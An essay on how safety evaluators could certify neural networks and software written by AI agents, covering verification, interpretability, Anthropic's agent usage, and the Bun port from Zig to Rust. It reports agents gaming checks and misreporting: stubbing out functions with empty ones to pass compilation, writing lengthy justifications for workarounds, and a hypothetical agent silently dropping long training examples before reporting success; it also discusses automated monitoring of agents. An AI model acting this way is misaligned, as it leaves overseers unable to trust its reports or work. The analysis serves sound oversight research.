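A verifier typically computes the range of values that each neuron can take, layer by layer, to bound the network's output. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The other outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier concludes that the sum lies between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active together. If safety requires a sum below 1.5, the network is safe but this calculation can't prove it.

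The verifier can split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is below 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1, which completes the proof. But each neuron that could be either active or inactive may need such a split, and splitting on 50 neurons gives 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion. Good verifiers avoid most splits by calculating tighter ranges. The program α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition since 2021, can handle image networks with millions of weights.

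Its results are real proofs about the implementation, but they don't help much with the classifier. A small change to an image alters each pixel slightly, and a person can see that the picture still shows a dog, but changing one word in a sentence can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. For example, "How do I make a bomb calorimeter?" is a chemistry student's question, but it becomes a harmful request without the last word. A proof that similar sentences get similar scores might even show that the classifier is wrong. Each robustness proof also covers only inputs close to a given one, so a million proofs about a million requests would leave nearly all other requests uncovered.

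### Whether a short explanation exists

Some researchers think the missing design description may never be written at a useful length. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to compress a terabyte-sized model into something a person can grasp. They would rather study these systems from the top down, through overall behaviour and broad patterns in the internals.

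The size of the classifier gives their argument some force. At two bytes each, its 100 million weights take up 200 megabytes, or 100,000 pages of text. Networks can often run with weights stored in a quarter of the space and little loss of accuracy, but that would still leave 25,000 pages. The abstract specification of seL4, by comparison, has 4,900 lines. Understanding how the classifier works may make its description much shorter, as it did for the network that picks the largest number. But that network had learned a simple rule, while the classifier has to handle slang, chemistry and the many ways people disguise a question. A complete description must be at least long enough to include the irregular facts the classifier has memorised.

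An evaluator may not need a complete account of the classifier. To establish that it ignores the customer's name, somebody has to explain only how names affect the score, and that explanation could be short. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, expects neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to give high confidence that a model is safe, but he thinks that using both would catch more problems than either one alone.

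On that view, interpretability fits the vulnerability analysis in the Common Criteria better than the design description. A design description has to be complete, and covering a quarter of prompts falls far short. In a vulnerability analysis, a single finding is enough to be useful. An evaluator who notices that the classifier relies heavily on the names of chemicals can try requests that describe a substance without naming it. If one gets through, the laboratory has found a flaw before the attackers did, even though nobody can explain what layer 7 does.

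## Systems and evidence written by AI agents

Nobody can write a full design description of the weapons classifier's network, but the company could describe the software around it, because its engineers wrote that software. Every scheme from the Orange Book to the AALs depends on engineers who understand the product and pass that understanding on through documents, test records and answers to the evaluator's questions. AI agents now write most of the code at some companies, and they can write the documents as well.

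Suppose an engineer tells an agent to retrain the classifier until it blocks 99 per cent of a set of harmful requests and almost none of a set of harmless ones. The agent writes the training program, chooses a method and runs forty experiments. It drops every training example longer than 400 tokens to make the experiments run faster. It then reports success and drafts the design documents. The engineer first learns of the cut-off when an evaluator asks why the examples stop at 400 tokens although the classifier accepts 512.

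The agent's records may help. A company can store every prompt, command and code change, which is more than most programmers record. But somebody still has to suspect that the decision matters and then find it in the logs of forty experiments.

### How much the agents do

Anthropic has published the most figures on code written by AI. According to its report *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. By September, Claude's share of code contributions was above 90 per cent, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which covers Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. According to the filing, the daily volume of code per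 engineer was also more than 45 times the 2024 average.

Anthropic sells Claude as a programming tool, so these figures also advertise it. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define what counts as a contribution, and that Anthropic concedes that several of its metrics haven't been independently verified.

Agents also do research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area where Claude works entirely by itself.

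In a study that Anthropic published in April, people chose a safety problem and the scoring rule, and agents designed every experiment. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. An evaluator who wanted to know why the method was designed as it was could have consulted only the agents and their logs.

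METR has checked some of this from inside Anthropic. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, mostly because AI assists researchers, not because it works alone. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

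According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see the use of AI to build AI as a sign that full automation of AI research is coming, which could leave people less able to understand and control AI. Others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The second view would reassure an evaluator only if people still read what the tools produce.

### Writing outpaces reading

People at Anthropic read a shrinking share of what its AI agents write, and the company describes human code review as a new bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents worked six times as many hours as the employees directing them. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), citing the same internal study, reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in agent sessions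 could take more than half the working week.

If an engineer wrote 100 lines of code a day in 2024, forty-five times as much would be 4,500 lines a day. If a careful reader manages 200 lines an hour, reading those lines would take over 22 hours.

Anthropic uses AI to monitor its AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at once on its busiest internal platform, and an automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a slower system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review. About 50 of them reach a person.

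### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days in May. Up to 64 copies of Claude did the work while he supervised. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product.

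Sumner wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many memory errors, the kind that had caused a long series of crashes and leaks in Bun. Claude first wrote a guide to translating each Zig pattern and a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Sumner read both. One agent then translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the translating agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

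Sumner read a lot of the code himself, side by side with the original, but not all of it. He also checked whether the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions. His main evidence was Bun's existing test suite of more than a million checks, which the agents had to pass without deleting or skipping any test. The Rust version went into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in June. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

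By July the Rust code came to about 780,000 lines. Sumner gives no reading speed, so the times below assume three:

| Lines read per hour | Hours to read the Rust code | Working years of 1,800 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,800 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 3,900 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 1,950 | 1.1 |

Sumner values the AI computing at about $165,000. At $100 an hour, one evaluator reading all the code at the middle speed would cost $390,000, more than twice as much. At their peak the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up would have taken 390 such readers.

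### What each EAL would require of Bun

Bun runs as a single program, and an error in one part can overwrite the data of another, so an evaluator would find it hard to exclude much of the code as irrelevant to security. The rough comparison of levels below assumes that the whole program counts, that the evaluator reads 200 lines an hour, and that the sample is 5 per cent.

| Level | Main work for the evaluator | Hours of code reading |
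|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Test the commands and interfaces against the manual | None |
| EAL2 and EAL3 | Study the main parts and the developer's tests | None |
| EAL4 | Compare descriptions of the modules with a sample of code | 195 |
| EAL5 | Also judge whether the structure is clear | 195 or more |
| EAL6 | Compare the design with all the code, and check a formal model | 3,900 |
| EAL7 | Also check formal specifications and repeat every test | 3,900 or more |

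The port would make little difference up to EAL3, because Bun's interfaces and main parts hardly changed. The test suite is stronger evidence than many developers could offer. However, EAL3's controls against tampering would have to cover the agents as well as the staff. Early in the port, one agent discarded changes while others were still working on the same files.

EAL4 requires a description of every module. The port began with 1,448 files, and agents could write a page about each within hours. The evaluator would have 1,448 pages to compare with the code and little assurance that anyone at the company had read them. The company must also supply the code in the form its developers use. Sumner preferred to correct the instructions that generated the code rather than edit the code by hand, so an evaluator could also ask for the translation guide and the agents' instructions.

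EAL7 is unrealistic for a program this size, and EAL6 is nearly so. An evaluator worried about memory errors could start with the about 27,000 lines of Rust in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes its checks, and finish them in 135 hours before turning to the parts written in C++. But safe Rust code can still contain the login server's flaw, since the language allows a program to read a count, check a password and write the count back.

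### What the reviews missed

Sumner lists 19 known errors that the port introduced, all since fixed. An evaluator making the usual comparison would have missed one of them. Zig's `assert` function runs the code inside its brackets in every version of a program. Rust's `debug_assert!` looks similar, but the code inside it is removed from the released version. In one place that code was necessary, so the feature worked for developers but broke for users.

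A reader comparing the two lines would have found that they matched. To see the error, the reader had to know exactly what each statement means in its language. ALC_TAT, the Common Criteria family for development tools, requires this kind of definition.

Another error was a limit of 64 that the agents had set for a block of stored filenames, where the original used a much larger number. A comment beside it marked the value as temporary. Large projects hit the limit and crashed. Anyone with time to think about that line could have asked whether the permanent value had ever replaced it.

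### A tool that nobody checks

Aviation regulators already have a rule for trusting tools. A manufacturer has to qualify any tool whose results nobody checks, and RTCA's standard for this, DO-330, has five *tool qualification levels*, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on the software's own level and on what the tool could do wrong:

| Software level | Tool writes code that nobody verifies | Tool checks code, and its result also justifies skipping other work | Tool only does a check that people would otherwise do |
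|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool that writes flight software can introduce errors, while a tool that checks it can only miss them. TQL-1 therefore requires about as much evidence for the tool as level A does for the flight software. At TQL-5, the manufacturer specifies what the tool must do in the project and shows that it does, without needing to know how the tool's maker built it.

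Suppose a coding agent writes the level A spoiler software. If engineers review every line against the requirements and run all the tests, the agent needs no qualification, and its errors are no worse than a human programmer's. If they accept its code without verifying it, the agent must be qualified at TQL-1. This requires a design description and a review of the agent's internals, which nobody can supply for a large neural network.

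Testing the agent instead would take a long time. To show that it makes a critical error in fewer than one task in 1,000, engineers would again need 4,603 trials without a failure, and each trial would be a representative task that they check in full. They would have to repeat much of this testing for a new version of the model. Under the aviation rule, then, people have to verify the agent's code, and do so more thoroughly at the higher software levels.

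An agent that only reviews code looks much easier to qualify, since TQL-5 would be enough if it replaced nothing but the review. The manufacturer still has to write down what the agent must detect. Tools at this level normally have a narrow task, such as recording which statements the tests ran. Engineers can't test a requirement like "Find anything wrong with this code", but they can test "Report every place where the program reads a shared count and writes it back in a separate step" by planting such errors and counting how many the agent reports.

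In the Bun port, agents both wrote and reviewed the code. Under the aviation rule, the tests verified part of the writing agents' output, and the reviewing agents were tools that would need their own qualification if they replaced human reviewers.

### A person who can explain the design

The most conservative answer is to refuse to certify a product unless someone at the company can explain it. Anthropic takes a similar position on its own models. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company doesn't expect it can safely let Claude build its successors without meaningful human oversight or understanding, and that it is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in charge.

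Bun offers some evidence that this can be done quickly. Sumner says the Rust code feels very similar to the Zig code, and that anyone who understood the old version understands the new one. But the agents were copying a design that people had worked on for five years. When agents design a product from the start, no one has that experience with the design. In Anthropic's own account, one employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

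Fewer people may also be learning how such systems work. The share of juniors among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 per cent to 9 per cent between January 2025 and June 2026. iXBT notes that the company was growing and reorganising at the same time, so the study can't show that AI caused the fall.

A company could satisfy this rule on paper by naming an engineer who has memorised the agents' explanation. An evaluator can make that harder by choosing a module at random, taking the documents away and asking, for example, what happens to the lockout if the store of counts stops responding. An engineer who understands the server will work out an answer, even if nobody wrote one down.

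The requirement is practical if it applies to a small part of the product. An engineer reading 200 lines an hour can read a 10,000-line kernel in 50 hours and has time to read it again. Requiring the same for all of Bun would remove most of the speed the project gained from using agents.

### Explanations that evaluators can test

Companies could also let agents write the explanations, as long as the evaluator tests whether they are true. Hubinger's proposal would allow this, because it lets developers demonstrate their understanding of a model by any method. Agents can update the documentation after every change, which vendors have seldom managed to do.

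Agents can also write convincing justifications for bad code. When Sumner told them to make the code compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. They also began adding long comments justifying their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to treat any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification as wrong, and the behaviour stopped within hours. The comments resemble the documents that Orange Book vendors wrote to satisfy evaluators, but an agent can produce thousands of them in a day.

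An explanation has to be tested against something other than itself. Suppose agents write in a design description that the login server updates its failure count in a single step. The laboratory gives the description, but not the code, to an engineer, who predicts that exactly five of fifty simultaneous wrong guesses will reach the password check. When the laboratory sends the guesses, all fifty reach it, so the description is false. For a more thorough test, a separate team could rebuild a module from its description. If the rebuilt module behaves differently from the original, the description has left something out.

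METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research. The report concluded that catastrophic risk from this research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

These tests work best for explanations that make exact predictions. An evaluator given 1,448 pages of sentences like "The module handles login failures securely" should reject them without testing, because they predict nothing. An explanation can also pass the tests even if nobody has asked the right question. An accurate description of the lockout will omit the attacker who makes four guesses after each of the owner's logins, unless someone thinks of that attack.

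### Machine-checked evidence and AI evaluators

Sumner comes closest to arguing for the third answer, relying on automatic checks and letting AI do most of the reading. He prefers compiler errors to a style guide that people have to enforce. He gives three reasons for trusting a million-line change: a test suite that doesn't depend on the programming language, reviewers that look for faults, and fixing the process when something goes wrong. Since the port, his team has run 11 rounds of AI security review and continuous tests with generated inputs.

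The results are good for a project of this size. Version 1.4 fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, while the port is known to have introduced 19 errors. Part of the improvement comes from checks that don't rely on AI judgement. The compiler rejects an error regardless of who wrote it, as a proof checker does with AI-written proofs, and an evaluator can rerun these checks independently. Someone still has to read the code to answer the remaining questions, such as whether a limit of 64 is sensible.

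Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer, which uses Claude, over past changes to its own code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. That is impressive, since skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them.

More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If each catches a third of the bugs and their misses are unrelated, two reviewers miss about 44 per cent, five miss about 13 per cent and ten miss less than 2 per cent. If they all miss the same bugs, ten reviewers still miss two thirds. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to be closer to the second case. Even human programmers working separately made overlapping mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

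The one-third figure may also overstate how well an AI evaluator would do on AI-written code, since Anthropic says the bugs in that analysis came from code its engineers wrote. If Claude both writes and reviews the code, author and reviewer might share a misunderstanding of a Rust statement, as may have happened with `debug_assert!`. Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether Claude's programming sessions succeeded, so errors of this kind could go unnoticed in its quality figures too.

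An evaluator could use a model from a different company than the builder's, but rival models are trained on much of the same published text. An AI builder and an AI evaluator might both have been trained on the 2020 paper that described the algorithm behind Infineon's timing leak as safe. The human evaluators who passed the chip might have read that paper too, so replacing them with AI wouldn't necessarily create the problem of shared errors, but it could repeat the same mistake in every laboratory at once.

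Before laboratories rely on AI evaluators, they can measure how much the evaluators' findings overlap with those of people. They could plant flaws in a product that agents wrote, have AI and human evaluators search separately, and count the flaws that only the people found. If those include the kind that would cause a disaster, the laboratory still needs people to read the parts of the code where such flaws could occur.
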